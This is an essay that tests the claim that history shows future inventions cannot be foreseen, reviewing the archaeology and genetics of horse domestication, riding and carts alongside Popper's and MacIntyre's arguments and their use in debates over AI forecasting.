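# Arguing from the history of technology that future advances cannot be foreseen

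## The argument and the conclusions drawn from it

One common argument about the future of technology starts from the history of the horse. For a very long time people hunted wild horses for meat. Later they tamed and rode them, and later still they hitched them to carts. People who make this argument claim that the hunters did not foresee riding and the riders did not foresee the cart, so we should not expect to foresee what comes next. People now often use this kind of history in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), and they draw contradictory conclusions from it.

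No one text is the standard version. In ANZ Bluenotes (2017), a bank's magazine, the riders of the past probably expected faster horses through selective breeding, along with better trails and saddles. Everything on that list is an improved version of what they already had. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), left horses out and used fire, the printing press and fossil fuels: nobody at the start of the printing or fossil fuel eras, he wrote, had much idea of the changes to come. The reasoning has the same shape each time. For the horse it goes like this:

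1. People who hunted horses did not foresee riding them.
2. People who rode horses did not foresee the cart.
3. They failed because of where they stood in history, and not because they were dim or careless: the next step depended on ideas and skills that nobody yet had.
4. We stand in the same position toward the next large change in technology.
5. Therefore we cannot foresee that change.

The premises about hunters and riders sound like plain history, but they are inferences from silence, since neither group left a record of what it expected. The order of events is also less tidy in the archaeology than in the story, though the argument would survive some reshuffling. More depends on the third premise, which turns "did not foresee" into "could not". A thousand riders who never thought of a cart do not show that a luckier or more inventive one could not have. (The philosopher Karl Popper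 tried to get to "could not" by logic alone, with no horses involved.)

The fourth premise is a historical analogy, an inference from how a past change went to how a present or future one will go. The analogy gets weaker the more we know about our next step that the riders did not know about theirs. As far as anyone can tell, nobody on the steppe was planning to build a cart, whereas people today are raising money to build the next technology.

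### Kind, date and effect

"Foresee" is ambiguous in the conclusion, because a change can be unpredictable in kind, in date or in effect. A change is unpredictable in kind when nobody can say which invention will come, as with a rider who expects better saddles but has no notion of a horse-drawn cart. It is unpredictable in date for a rider who has watched an ox drag a sledge and might well picture a horse pulling a load, but has no idea whether that is one generation off or a hundred. It is unpredictable in effect for a villager who sees the first cart and knows what the invention is and when it came, but cannot tell that carts will lead to roads, long-distance freight and armies in chariots.

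Better-documented inventions show that people can foresee one thing about an invention, such as its kind, and fail to foresee others, such as its date or effects. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected several cases in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A blog reprinted one chapter as Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, wrote that people might build fast chariots that move "without the help of animals". He was right about the kind of vehicle some six centuries before the automobile, but in the passage Clarke quotes he didn't say when such chariots would appear or how they would change a city. Clarke called the passage more an act of faith than of logic, which seems fair.

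According to Clarke, the English mathematician Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, and he spent much of his fortune trying to build a machine based on them. Engineers of his day could not make cogs and gears as precise as he needed. A dozen years after his death, his biographer declared that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. Electronics vindicated Babbage in the 1940s, more than a century later than he had expected.

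Even inventors seem to do badly at predicting the effects of their inventions. According to a University of Houston series on the history of machines, Thomas Edison expected his phonograph to preserve deathbed testaments, and the developers of radio aimed to replace the telegraph, with no thought of entertaining the public. James Watt considered transportation a "gross and unsafe use" of his steam engine. These men already had the invention, so they did not have to guess what it would be or when it would arrive. Stanford News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says* reports that the economist Nathan Rosenberg made the general point at a Stanford conference. He said that people who witnessed the birth of the telephone, the laser and the computer did not always accurately imagine the social and economic results. "Not always" is much weaker than "never", and it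 is about as much as a list of anecdotes can support.

Kevin Kelly, who writes on technology, recalls in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* that Clarke said anyone could imagine a horseless carriage. Clarke thought it was hard to imagine what would follow once everybody had one, such as vast parking lots and drive-through services.

Clarke thought some inventions were unpredictable in kind. His test was whether Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo or Benjamin Franklin could understand how a device worked if they were shown it. He thought they could understand a diesel engine or a helicopter, but not a television set or a nuclear reactor, because these rely on facts that nobody had discovered in their lifetimes. Kelly points out that Clarke had no data to support his classification, and admits that his own updated list is just as subjective. He suspects that an invention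 feels "expected" when it has a good analogy in ordinary life or fantasy.

By that standard the cart looks like an expected invention. A rider who saw one would understand it immediately, though this doesn't show that the rider could have thought of it beforehand, which is much harder. The cart is therefore a poor stand-in for the reactor, and the argument that the next invention will be inconceivable would be stronger without the horse example.

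Whether a forecaster predicted the right kind of invention also depends on how specifically one describes the invention. In Clarke's example, the atomic bomb, scientists who expected to release the energy of the nucleus were right about "atomic energy" but wrong about the device. He wrote that they almost certainly pictured complicated electrical machinery, and that until about 1940 nearly all of them would have laughed at the idea of releasing the energy by bringing pieces of metal together.

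### What the argument can target in AI

Three terms recur in the AI dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term more loosely, for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, and say they have no very precise definition in mind. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

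AGI and superintelligence are defined by what a machine can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on people. A forecast of transformative AI is therefore a claim about effects, but someone who predicts AGI by a given year has predicted only a kind of technology and a date.

The riders in the horse story had no concept of a cart, but we have a concept of AGI, and large companies say they are trying to build it. So someone who uses the horse argument against a forecast of AGI can hardly mean that nobody has thought of AGI. They might mean that nobody can predict when it will arrive, or that nobody can predict what it will do. They might also mean that "AGI" is as coarse a label as "atomic energy" was, and that the real machine will surprise the people who now use the term.

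In *The one sure prediction*, a set of slides for a 2013 AI conference, the AI researcher Henry Kautz combined roughly this last view with the one about effects. He wrote that we are "remarkably bad" at predicting both the form a technology will take and how it will change our lives, and that the real outcome is rarely even on our list of possible futures. He also raised a practical worry that most versions of the argument leave out. If we can see a change coming only when it is almost upon us, we have little time to alter how it turns out.

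### Three conclusions from one history

People draw three different conclusions about AI from this history, and nobody can consistently hold all three. Some conclude that we should suspend judgment about whether a transformation is coming. Others think a transformation is likely and expect it to go beyond anything we can imagine. A third group discounts the bold forecasts now in circulation and thinks the transformations they describe probably will not arrive.

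Cowen makes the plainest case for suspending judgment in his Marginal Revolution post. He wrote that "Radical agnosticism is the correct response" and that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. Other writers base advice on the same attitude. Commoncog's *Letter to a Young Person Worrying About AI* tells its reader to plan for fast adaptation, as good businesspeople do, and to feel free to ignore any essay that tries to predict the future. A World Economic Forum piece (2017) starts with the carriages that once alarmed horse owners, notes that unknown unknowns are unknowable by definition, and recommends scenario planning, in which a firm prepares for several possible futures without betting on one.

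Cowen went from agnosticism to urging his readers to "take the plunge" with AI, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied sharply in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea how this will go". Alexander imagines astronomers who spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by the fact that the outcome was unknown. He also rejects the inference that each outcome must be unlikely because many are possible. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, with "they kill everyone" as one entry, does not make the chance of death 1 percent, because the entries are neither equally likely nor equally specific. He applies the same reasoning to dates, writing that when you have no idea when something will happen, sometimes the answer is "soon".

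Alexander is right that we cannot infer safety from ignorance, but Cowen did not quite rely on that inference. He argued separately for going ahead on the grounds that the calm of recent decades will end whatever we do about AI, so we cannot choose to stand still. Alexander's reply does not address this argument. One can still doubt it, because slowing one technology does not require the whole world to stand still.

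A bigger problem for Cowen is that he is not very agnostic. He forecasts AI's effects himself when he calls it a "transformational" advance and expects its benefits to considerably outweigh its harms. He also grants that people can predict the short-term results of a new technology, if imperfectly. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* pressed this point, arguing that engineers can tell in advance that a certain reactor design might melt down, regardless of how nuclear power affects society over a century. Some of the dangers people attribute to AI may be similarly predictable. If so, an argument about the long-run effects of printing does not apply to them.

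People can also assign a probability to an outcome they cannot foresee. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent, which is not a claim to know what will happen. That number may be far too high, or he may have no good basis for it, but the horse argument as it stands gives no reason to prefer a lower one.

Tim Urban, a popular writer on technology, draws the second conclusion, that the future will be beyond imagining. In a talk covered by Knowledge at Wharton, he imagined bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present, where Urban thinks he would die of shock. For Washington to have the same effect on someone brought to 1750, he would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from before farming, because Leonardo from 1500 would not be shocked enough. Urban takes this as a sign of how much faster technology now moves, and people who reason this way expect the next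 change of that size to take less time than the last. But past people's failure to imagine later advances does not by itself imply that more are coming. Most people who ever rode a horse died before the next major advance in transport. Urban's conclusion also requires the premise that technology is accelerating, which the horse sequence does not establish.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, discounts such forecasts. In an essay from his series on the future of robotics and AI, he lists seven ways of thinking that lead people to mistaken predictions, including predictions about AGI. He writes that such mistakes make people fear things "that are not going to happen", which is itself a fairly confident prediction. The horse story also fits his case poorly, because the riders in it expected too little. To show that forecasters tend to expect too much, Brooks needs cases where they did,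 and he has to look for those in forecasts about AI and robots.

### Two camps, and some people who fit neither

Fisher and Severini, two scholars at Georgetown University, think disagreements of this sort are what the AI debate is mostly about. Their thesis is that the people in it are divided by their views of history and technological change more than by any fact about the machines. They set aside whether AI will be good or bad and ask only who thinks it will transform society. "Transformationalists" hold that continued AI development will have a profound effect on society. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Fisher and Severini then split each camp into a strong and a weak form:

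| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Mustafa Suleyman) | It is likely, if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible (Nick Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology over the long run (Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu) | Long-run prediction is worth attempting, but the transformationalists use the wrong models (Theodore Modis) |

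The views of Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, fit awkwardly with the horse argument. In 1983 he wrote that a technological singularity, a runaway change that would end human affairs as we know them, was bound to come. He added that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted, but that this was not important. So he accepted that the kind of change was unpredictable, at least in its details, but claimed to be nearly certain about the scale of its effect.

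The best support for the thesis is the long quarrel between Kurzweil, an inventor, and Modis, a forecaster. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book, so the two are to a large extent looking at the same numbers. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in them. Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit. Kurzweil's answer is that they differ only over how long the leveling off will take. No fact about how a chip works is going to settle that. (Modis's curves have had their own trouble. In 2005 he expected internet use to stabilize at about 72 percent, and Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 percent and rising.)

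Other parts of their case fit the thesis less well. They say the debate turns on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, over what time frame one can make predictions, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. The second and third depend on how one reads history, but whether a machine can be intelligent is a question in the philosophy of mind, and views about carts or steam engines have little bearing on it. One of Acemoglu's reasons for doubt is an engineering claim, which experiments can refute. He argued in 2024 that an AI that learns from human behavior will not do better than humans where good information about the desired outcome is lacking.

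The sorting is open to dispute, as Fisher and Severini partly concede when they call the contrasts "stylized" and the skeptics "eclectic". Their chapter on the skeptics includes economists who conclude that AI may well transform productivity in the coming decades. "Strong" also means something different in each camp. A strong transformationalist is as confident as possible in a long-range forecast, while a strong skeptic such as Boden has almost no confidence in any long-range forecast. Anyone who fully accepted the horse argument would hold a view close to Boden's, and would have to object to Modis's curves as much as to Kurzweil's.

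Cowen does not fit anywhere in the table. He agrees with the transformationalists that AI will overturn most of our arrangements, and with the strong skeptics of long-range forecasting that nobody can foresee the result. These beliefs are compatible if he means that the change will be large and its direction unknown, but he contradicts this by adding that the good will outweigh the bad.

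## What happened between hunting horses and driving them

People had carts by about 3400 BCE, and cattle seem to have pulled them. Genetic evidence suggests that horses did not carry people on a large scale until about 2200 BCE. Some people may have ridden much earlier, and researchers still disagree about who and when. These dates fit poorly with the popular story, in which people hunted horses, then rode them, then hitched them to carts.

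### From prey to livestock

Stone Age hunters killed wild horses at Schöningen in Germany and at Solutré in France, and people north of the Caspian Sea were still hunting them around 5500 BCE. *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* (Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd, 2026) treats most of the horses from the Caspian sites as wild because the other animals there were wild. By about the same date, people farther west on the steppe, near the Dnipro river, kept cattle. Sheep and goats, and then cattle, reached the lower Volga by about 4700 BCE. A few centuries later, people on the middle Volga were placing the heads and hooves of horses in human graves alongside those of sheep, goats and cattle, but not those of wild animals. This may mean, as Anthony and colleagues think, that people had begun to treat horses as something other than prey, although people can also honor an animal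 they hunt.

The best-known early evidence of horse keeping comes from Botai, a settlement in northern Kazakhstan from about 3500 BCE. Horses made up 99 percent of the animals its people ate. Excavators found possible corrals, horse manure in pits, and fats in pottery that may come from mare's milk.

They also found worn teeth, and much of the dispute is about them. A bit, the mouthpiece of a bridle, rubs against the front of a horse's lower second premolar. To learn what that wear looks like, Anthony and a colleague fitted four horses with bits made of rope and other organic materials and had people ride each horse for 150 hours. They compared these horses' teeth with those of modern horses that had worn metal bits, and with 177 teeth from mustangs and Ice Age horses that had never worn a bit. A worn facet of 3 millimeters or more was a significant sign of a bit. Five of the 19 measurable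 teeth from Botai had facets of 3 to 6 millimeters.

Taylor and Barrón-Ortiz (2021), in *Rethinking the evidence for early horse domestication at Botai*, compared the Botai teeth with those of wild Ice Age horses from North America and rejected the case for bits. They also noted that the Botai animals were Przewalski's horses, a different lineage from the one people ride today. Anthony and colleagues report that Taylor and Barrón-Ortiz see Botai as a place where people hunted wild horses in large numbers. Both sides rely on wild Ice Age teeth but draw opposite conclusions from them. Even if bits did cause the wear, that doesn't establish riding. The archaeologist Alan Outram, quoted in WNYC's *Scientists find signs of horse riding in ancient human remains*, says that bit wear demonstrates harnessing and not specifically riding.

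Better evidence for horse keeping at Botai came later, from DNA. *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* (Librado, Tressières and colleagues, 2024) estimated the average time between generations of horses. In the 36 Botai horses in the study, that interval had shortened about as much as it did later, when people bred modern horses in quantity. The herds around Botai had also been shrinking for about 20 generations. Librado and colleagues suggest that the villagers responded to a failing meat supply by penning horses and breeding them younger, which would mean they kept horses mainly for meat.

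### When people began to ride

The date of the first riders also matters to the history of human migration. *Early Pastoral Economies and Herding Transitions in Eastern Eurasia* describes how Anthony argued from the Botai finds that riding had begun by about 3000 BCE, and how other researchers then used early riding to explain great migrations. The most important was that of the Yamnaya, herders from north of the Black and Caspian Seas who moved deep into Europe around 3000 BCE.

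Ancient horse DNA has weakened that explanation. *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (Librado, Khan and colleagues, 2021) used 273 ancient genomes to trace modern domestic horses to the steppe around the lower Volga and Don rivers. Horses of this lineage appeared well outside the steppe only around 2200 to 2000 BCE, and then replaced nearly all other horses. If the Yamnaya had ridden into Europe, their horses' ancestry should appear there along with their own. But horses from the Corded Ware culture had almost none of that horse ancestry, even though the Corded Ware people had a great deal of steppe ancestry.

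The 2024 paper used 475 ancient genomes to date the boom in horse breeding. The breeding population of the modern lineage grew about 13.7-fold within 30 generations. If a generation lasted about eight years, as is normal for horses, the boom began around 2190 BCE. It could have begun as early as the Yamnaya migration only if generations lasted about 27 years, which is longer than horses usually live even with modern veterinary care. Around the time of the boom, the average generation shortened from 7.4 years to 3.5, which suggests that breeders were trying to produce horses quickly.

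Anthony and colleagues reply that this evidence dates mass breeding, not the first riders. They also object that the four Corded Ware horses came from a single ritual site in Bavaria. When another team reanalyzed the 2021 data, six of the ten best-fitting models included some steppe ancestry in those horses and four included none. Librado's team then repeated the analysis with more horses, though no new Corded Ware ones, and again found no steppe ancestry in them. The objection about first riders seems logically right to me, since a few hundred people riding half-tame horses might leave no mark on the genomes. Librado and colleagues accept it and do not rule out riding before 2200 BCE, provided that it stayed local and small.

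Riding might, however, leave marks on the riders' own bones. Trautmann, Frînculeasa and colleagues (2023), in *First bioanthropological evidence for Yamnaya horsemanship*, examined 217 skeletons, mostly from southeast Europe, for six traits associated with riding, including strong muscle attachments on the thigh and pelvis, hip sockets stretched into an oval, worn vertebrae and injuries typical of a fall. They counted anyone with at least four traits as a likely rider. Five Yamnaya men from between 3021 and 2501 BCE met this threshold, as did a man from Csongrád in Hungary who lived more than a thousand years earlier. The strongest case, a man from Strejnicu in Romania who died in his thirties, scored on all six traits, though his pelvis was too incomplete to measure the hip socket.

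*Tracing horseback riding and transport in the human skeleton* (Hosek, James and Taylor, 2024) criticizes this way of identifying riders, arguing that each trait could have other causes, such as squatting or driving a wagon. Anthony and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the 2023 study, answer that they identify riders by the combination of traits. For instance, nearly all the Yamnaya skeletons had marks from squatting, but only a few had oval hip sockets. They add that the wagons of the period seem to have had no raised seat for a driver.

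That is a fair reply, but judging how strongly a combination of four traits suggests riding requires knowing how often it occurs in people who never rode. Trautmann and colleagues wrote that nobody had done a comprehensive study with reliable control groups. Nine of their 217 skeletons passed the test, including two from a period when other evidence makes riding certain. A false-positive rate of about 4 percent could account for all nine.

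Genetic research on horses from 2025 narrows the dispute somewhat. The review *Integrative Advances in Equine Genomics From Reference Assemblies to Evolutionary History* describes how Liu and colleagues tracked 266 stretches of DNA linked to known traits through ancient and modern horses. Strong selection began around 5,000 years ago near ZFPM1, a gene that affects fear and anxiety in mice. Selection on GSDMC, a gene associated with back shape, began around 4,750 years ago, and the favored version was common by about 4,150 years ago. In mice, changes to GSDMC affected the spine, coordination and muscle strength.

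Anthony and colleagues take these dates as evidence of riding before 2700 BCE, and note that the method tends to place the start of selection too late. The geneticists call the same period "early taming". A calmer horse is easier to milk or pen, so the earlier date is weak evidence of riding. The change in the back is more suggestive. Undisputed images of people on horses, and written mentions of them, first appear in Mesopotamia early in the second millennium BCE.

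### Cattle and the first carts

The evidence for early vehicles is much less disputed. Mischka (2011), in *The Neolithic burial sequence at Flintbek LA 3, north Germany*, dated cart tracks beneath a burial mound near the Baltic to between 3420 and 3385 BCE. She statistically combined radiocarbon dates from 32 samples with the order of the site's layers, which gave a far narrower range than one sample could.

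Other finds are about as old. In a pit at Bronocice in Poland, excavators found a pot with a small drawing of what looks like a four-wheeled wagon. *Bronocice Funnel Beaker Vessel with Wagon Motif* (Milisauskas, Kruk and Hudson, 2019) dates a cattle bone from the same level of the pit to between 3637 and 3373 BCE. A wooden wheel and axle from a marsh in Slovenia are a century or two younger than the Flintbek tracks. Clay tablets from Uruk in Iraq that show wagons are about as old as the Polish pot, but their dates are less certain because the tablets were not found in their original place.

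Archaeologists cannot easily say where the wagon began, because such distant places have such similar dates. In *Wheeled Vehicles*, Klimscha describes it as spreading rapidly between the North Sea and the Middle East. Klimscha and Neumann think it may have started north of the Black Sea, where an early sequence runs from sledges to wheeled vehicles. They also report ploughs, yokes and pictures of cattle teams in central Europe that are as old as the wagons there or slightly older. According to *From the Eurasian Steppes to the Roman Circuses*, a review of early horse breeding, oxen pulled the first heavy, solid-wheeled vehicles in the Near East. Donkeys or crosses between asses and onagers (a kind of wild ass) replaced them, and horses came last.

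The spoked wheel made a much lighter vehicle possible. According to the review, this raised travel speed across the steppe from two miles per hour to ten. The earliest known spoked-wheel chariots come from graves of the Sintashta culture, east of the Ural Mountains, from about 2000 to 1800 BCE. The horses in those graves belonged to the modern lineage.

| Change | Strongest evidence | Earliest claim |
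|---|---|---|
| Keeping horses | About 3500 BCE, Botai | About 4500 BCE, graves on the Volga |
| Wheeled vehicles | About 3400 BCE, tracks at Flintbek | Before 3500 BCE, clay models that may have had wheels |
| Horse travel on a large scale | About 2200 BCE, horse genomes | About 3000 BCE, the Yamnaya migrations |
| Riding | Early second millennium BCE, images and texts | Before 4200 BCE, one skeleton from Hungary |
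| Spoked-wheel chariots | About 2000 to 1800 BCE, Sintashta graves | About 2200 BCE, a wider date for the same culture |

If the genetic dating is right, wagons preceded widespread riding by about 1,200 years, and the popular belief that riding came first is wrong. Anthony and colleagues argue for earlier riding, which would close much of that gap. The 2023 study estimated that around a fifth of the Yamnaya population it examined rode habitually. But the Yamnaya also had wagons, and sometimes buried them with their dead, so these riders had no need to foresee the cart. The man from Csongrád is the only likely rider in that study who clearly lived before the first known carts. The argument's second premise is that people who rode horses did not foresee the cart, but there may have been hardly any riders before carts existed.

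The story could still hold if "cart" means a horse-drawn vehicle. Librado and colleagues argued in 2021 that riding came before the chariot, because modern-type horses had reached Bohemia, the lower Danube and Anatolia before the earliest evidence of chariots. But according to Anthony and colleagues, Taylor, the critic of the Botai evidence, and his coauthors think widespread riding began only after about 1500 BCE. That is several centuries after the chariot, so the story's last two steps would be in the wrong order.

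### One step ahead and several

The corrected history can still be used to ask what people might have foreseen. That depends on what they already had.

A hunter on the lower Volga around 4700 BCE, whose neighbors had begun to keep sheep, could easily have guessed that people might keep horses too, since it is the same practice with another animal. Riding would have been a less likely guess, but not an absurd one. A clay figure from southeast Bulgaria, made around 5000 BCE, shows a person astride a bull or ox, so somebody had thought of sitting on a large animal well before there is any evidence of people on horses. That idea may never have reached the Volga, though. The people of Botai had fewer examples to reason from, because the only other domestic animals they kept were dogs.

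The farmers who had the first carts were used to yoking cattle, and people in the region dragged loads on sledges, sometimes over rollers. Writers disagree about how big a leap it was from this to the wheel. According to *Discover* magazine, it "didn't take a genius" to see that a sledge would move better with something turning beneath it. Anthony, quoted in Mental Floss' *Who Actually Invented The Wheel?*, calls the combination of wheel and axle "the real stroke of brilliance". The article adds that the work needed precision only metal tools could give, and that these tools were not widespread until around 4000 BCE.

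I think both can be right. It is fairly easy to imagine a sledge that rolls, and much harder to make a wheel that turns freely on its axle without wobbling. Someone could have foreseen the vehicle in kind without being able to build it, or to say when anyone would. (The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used the wheel to argue for something stronger, that nobody can predict an invention without already inventing it.)

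People in the ancient Americas made small clay figurines on wheels, but as far as anyone knows they never made carts, the most important use of the wheel elsewhere. ArchAtlas, an online atlas of archaeology, notes that wheeled vehicles are not much use without animals to pull them and a good way of harnessing them. The makers of the figurines had no oxen or horses.

The horse-drawn cart was probably the easiest development to foresee, though in the popular story no one could have imagined it. By the later third millennium BCE, people in the Near East had watched oxen pull vehicles for centuries and had tried donkeys and hybrids in their place. Anyone there who also saw a tame horse only had to imagine harnessing it instead.

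A wheelwright around 2100 BCE who knew both carts and horses might have guessed that a lighter wheel would suit a faster animal, but a farmer at Flintbek around 3400 BCE could hardly have foreseen the chariot. He would have had to imagine both the spoked wheel and horses calm enough and strong enough in the back to work for long hours. Herders in a distant part of the steppe bred those horses over centuries, and they can't have known which genes they were favoring.

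The chance of correctly predicting a chain of inventions falls quickly as the chain gets longer, even when each guess is reasonable. If an observer has a one in three chance of guessing each step, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing four in a row is one in 81. These numbers are only an illustration, and a real observer who understood one step might do better on the next. The more serious problem is that later steps can depend on inventions that seem unrelated to the subject.

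If people were riding by 3500 BCE, more than two thousand years passed before mounted soldiers became important, after about 1200 BCE. Anthony and colleagues attribute the delay to Bronze Age bows, which were too long to use well on horseback. Riders became dangerous archers only after somebody invented a short, powerful bow around 1200 BCE. Two centuries later, metalworkers began to cast arrowheads in large numbers and to a standard weight. If this is right, a Yamnaya herder could have known everything about horses and still not have foreseen cavalry, because it depended on later advances in archery and metalworking.

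The wagon's effects on ordinary life were also hard to foresee when people first built it. On the steppe, families could load a wagon with tents, food and water and follow their herds for months, far from the river valleys. Anthony and colleagues think this way of life also depended on riding, and cite an estimate that a mounted herder in Mongolia can manage three times as many sheep as one on foot. A farmer who built a cart to bring in the harvest might have expected it to lighten his work, but he had little reason to expect that people with carts would soon be living on open grassland thousands of kilometers across.

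### What nobody wrote down

The discussion above concerns what people could have guessed, and no record survives of what they did guess. The hunters of the Caspian steppe, the villagers of Botai and the Yamnaya left no writing, and the early tablets from Uruk show wagons but contain no predictions about transport. The only evidence that these people failed to foresee the next step is that it took a long time to arrive.

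The long delay between hunting horses and driving them is weak evidence that nobody foresaw driving them, because the delay has other possible explanations. People may have had the idea but lacked the tools, as Babbage did with his computer. They may have had no use for it, or tried it once and failed. A herder on the Don in 3000 BCE could have told her children that horses would one day pull wagons, and her prediction would have left no archaeological trace.

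The pot from Bronocice shows how little we can recover. The person who scratched the drawing on it knew what a wagon was and chose to show one. Milisauskas and colleagues list how scholars have interpreted the drawing. Some see a road, fields and a river, and others see a calendar, or cattle pulling the sun across the sky. One scholar has connected the wagon with the Chinese character for "south". After reviewing these readings, they write that "We will never truly know what happened in the lives" of the people there. It is even harder to know what those people expected to happen next.

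## The case that inventions cannot be foreseen

Nobody can check what a herder on the Don expected, so archaeology cannot turn "did not foresee" into "could not foresee". Karl Popper thought that logic could. His target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to predict the next stage from them. In a preface of 1957 to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, he wrote that he had now refuted such theories "for strictly logical reasons". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument, which has five steps:

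1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Mises Wire notes that the second step is the important one. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had understood what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

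Popper admitted that this falls short of a proof, and he published a longer one in *The Open Universe* (1982). It concerns a "scientific predictor", either a person or a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results. Roughly, if the predictor arrives today at a result it was due to reach tomorrow, it has reached the result early, not predicted it. An outsider with a faster machine might still predict the result, so Popper extended the claim to whole societies of predictors who share their results, and humanity as a whole has no outsider who could predict its results.

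He held that the argument rules out predictions of history only "to the extent" that new knowledge may influence history, and that an economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. For example, medical discoveries will affect how many people are seventy in 2080, but that number cannot exceed the number born in 2010.

Critics doubted that Popper had described his opponents fairly. Mises Wire mentions a reading of Karl Marx as describing only tendencies, which need not prevail, and Herbert Marcuse's review of the book, *Historical Laws*, called Popper's construction of historicism selective. That dispute doesn't affect the logic of the proof. The proof's first step is a more awkward problem, because it is itself a generalization about history. Anyone who uses the proof to say that the coming century is unpredictable has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and changing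 how people live, which is already a vague forecast.

### Predicting the wheel

The best-known example of this argument is in Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). MacIntyre credited the example to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

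MacIntyre concluded that it makes no sense to speak of predicting a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to contain the concept. He applied this to Greek tragedy and Martin Luther's theology as well as to technology. He wrote that physicists can tell us a good deal about how heat will behave, but nothing about the parts of future physics that depend on radically new ideas.

The word "radically" is there to answer the objection that people predicted flying machines long before anyone built one. MacIntyre argued that anybody who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine is new but not radically new. He also excluded prophecies made without rational grounds, such as the one about aircraft attributed to Mother Shipton, a legendary prophetess of the sixteenth century. He would presumably have excluded Roger Bacon's prediction of fast chariots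 too.

These restrictions protect the thesis, but the wheel may not satisfy them. People who dragged sledges over rollers already had the idea of a load moving on something round, and one could describe a wheel as a roller that stays attached. (MacIntyre's wheel also has spokes, which people added more than a thousand years after the first solid wheels.) The horse-drawn cart fails more clearly, because thinking of it took no more conceptual novelty for someone who knew tame horses and ox carts than thinking of a flying machine did for someone who knew birds. So MacIntyre's argument gives almost no support to the horse story, though the two have the same conclusion.

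MacIntyre took another argument about discovery from mathematical logic. It concerns a hypothetical program that analyzes the state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians, then names some formulas that nobody has yet proved but somebody will prove within ten years. MacIntyre thought the program would need a decision procedure, a mechanical method for telling which formulas are provable. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such method exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. MacIntyre inferred that the unpredictability of mathematics is "a truth of logic".

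That inference is hasty. Church ruled out a method that gives the right answer for every formula, but MacIntyre's program, as he says himself, has to identify only some. A program that was right four times out of five would be a very useful forecaster without being a decision procedure. A program could even check every possible proof up to a given length, though it would take absurdly long, and because it would find the proofs itself, it would be doing the mathematics rather than forecasting it. This is the same difficulty as in the story of the wheel, and Church's result adds nothing to it.

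His historical example also supports his case less than it seems to. He wrote that nobody could have rationally predicted Alan Turing's theorem of the 1930s, on which much of computer science rests. But the mathematician David Hilbert had publicly posed the problem behind it in the 1920s, and Church and Turing solved it independently within months of each other. A well-informed mathematician in 1930 could reasonably have expected an answer fairly soon, but could not have known how the proof would go, or that Turing would describe an imaginary computing machine to give it.

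### Decisions, rivals and accidents

MacIntyre thought new concepts were only one of four sources of unpredictability. He was working on the subject by March 1972, when he gave the lecture *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* at American University. A blog post about the recording, *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021), lists the Battle of Gettysburg and Gödel's theorem among the lecture's topics. *After Virtue* contains the developed version of his argument.

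Decisions that people have not yet made are another source of unpredictability. While I am still choosing between two actions, I cannot predict which I will take. An observer who knows me well might be able to, but he cannot predict his own undecided actions, and some of those will affect mine.

Rivalry is another source of unpredictability. Each side tries to guess what the other will do while misleading the other about its own plans. In real life, several such contests go on at once among the same people, who may not know which one they are in. MacIntyre describes a board game of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost. Unlike Lee, who did not know he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg, the player knows from the start which units will fight, on what ground and for how long.

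The last source is plain accident, such as the molehill that killed William III or Napoleon's cold at Waterloo.

A government may cancel the funding for an invention, a company may hide its progress, or the one person who understands the machine may die. Such events make it hard to say when an invention will arrive, even if people can conceive of it in advance. They also make its effects harder to foresee, because other people have yet to decide what to do with it.

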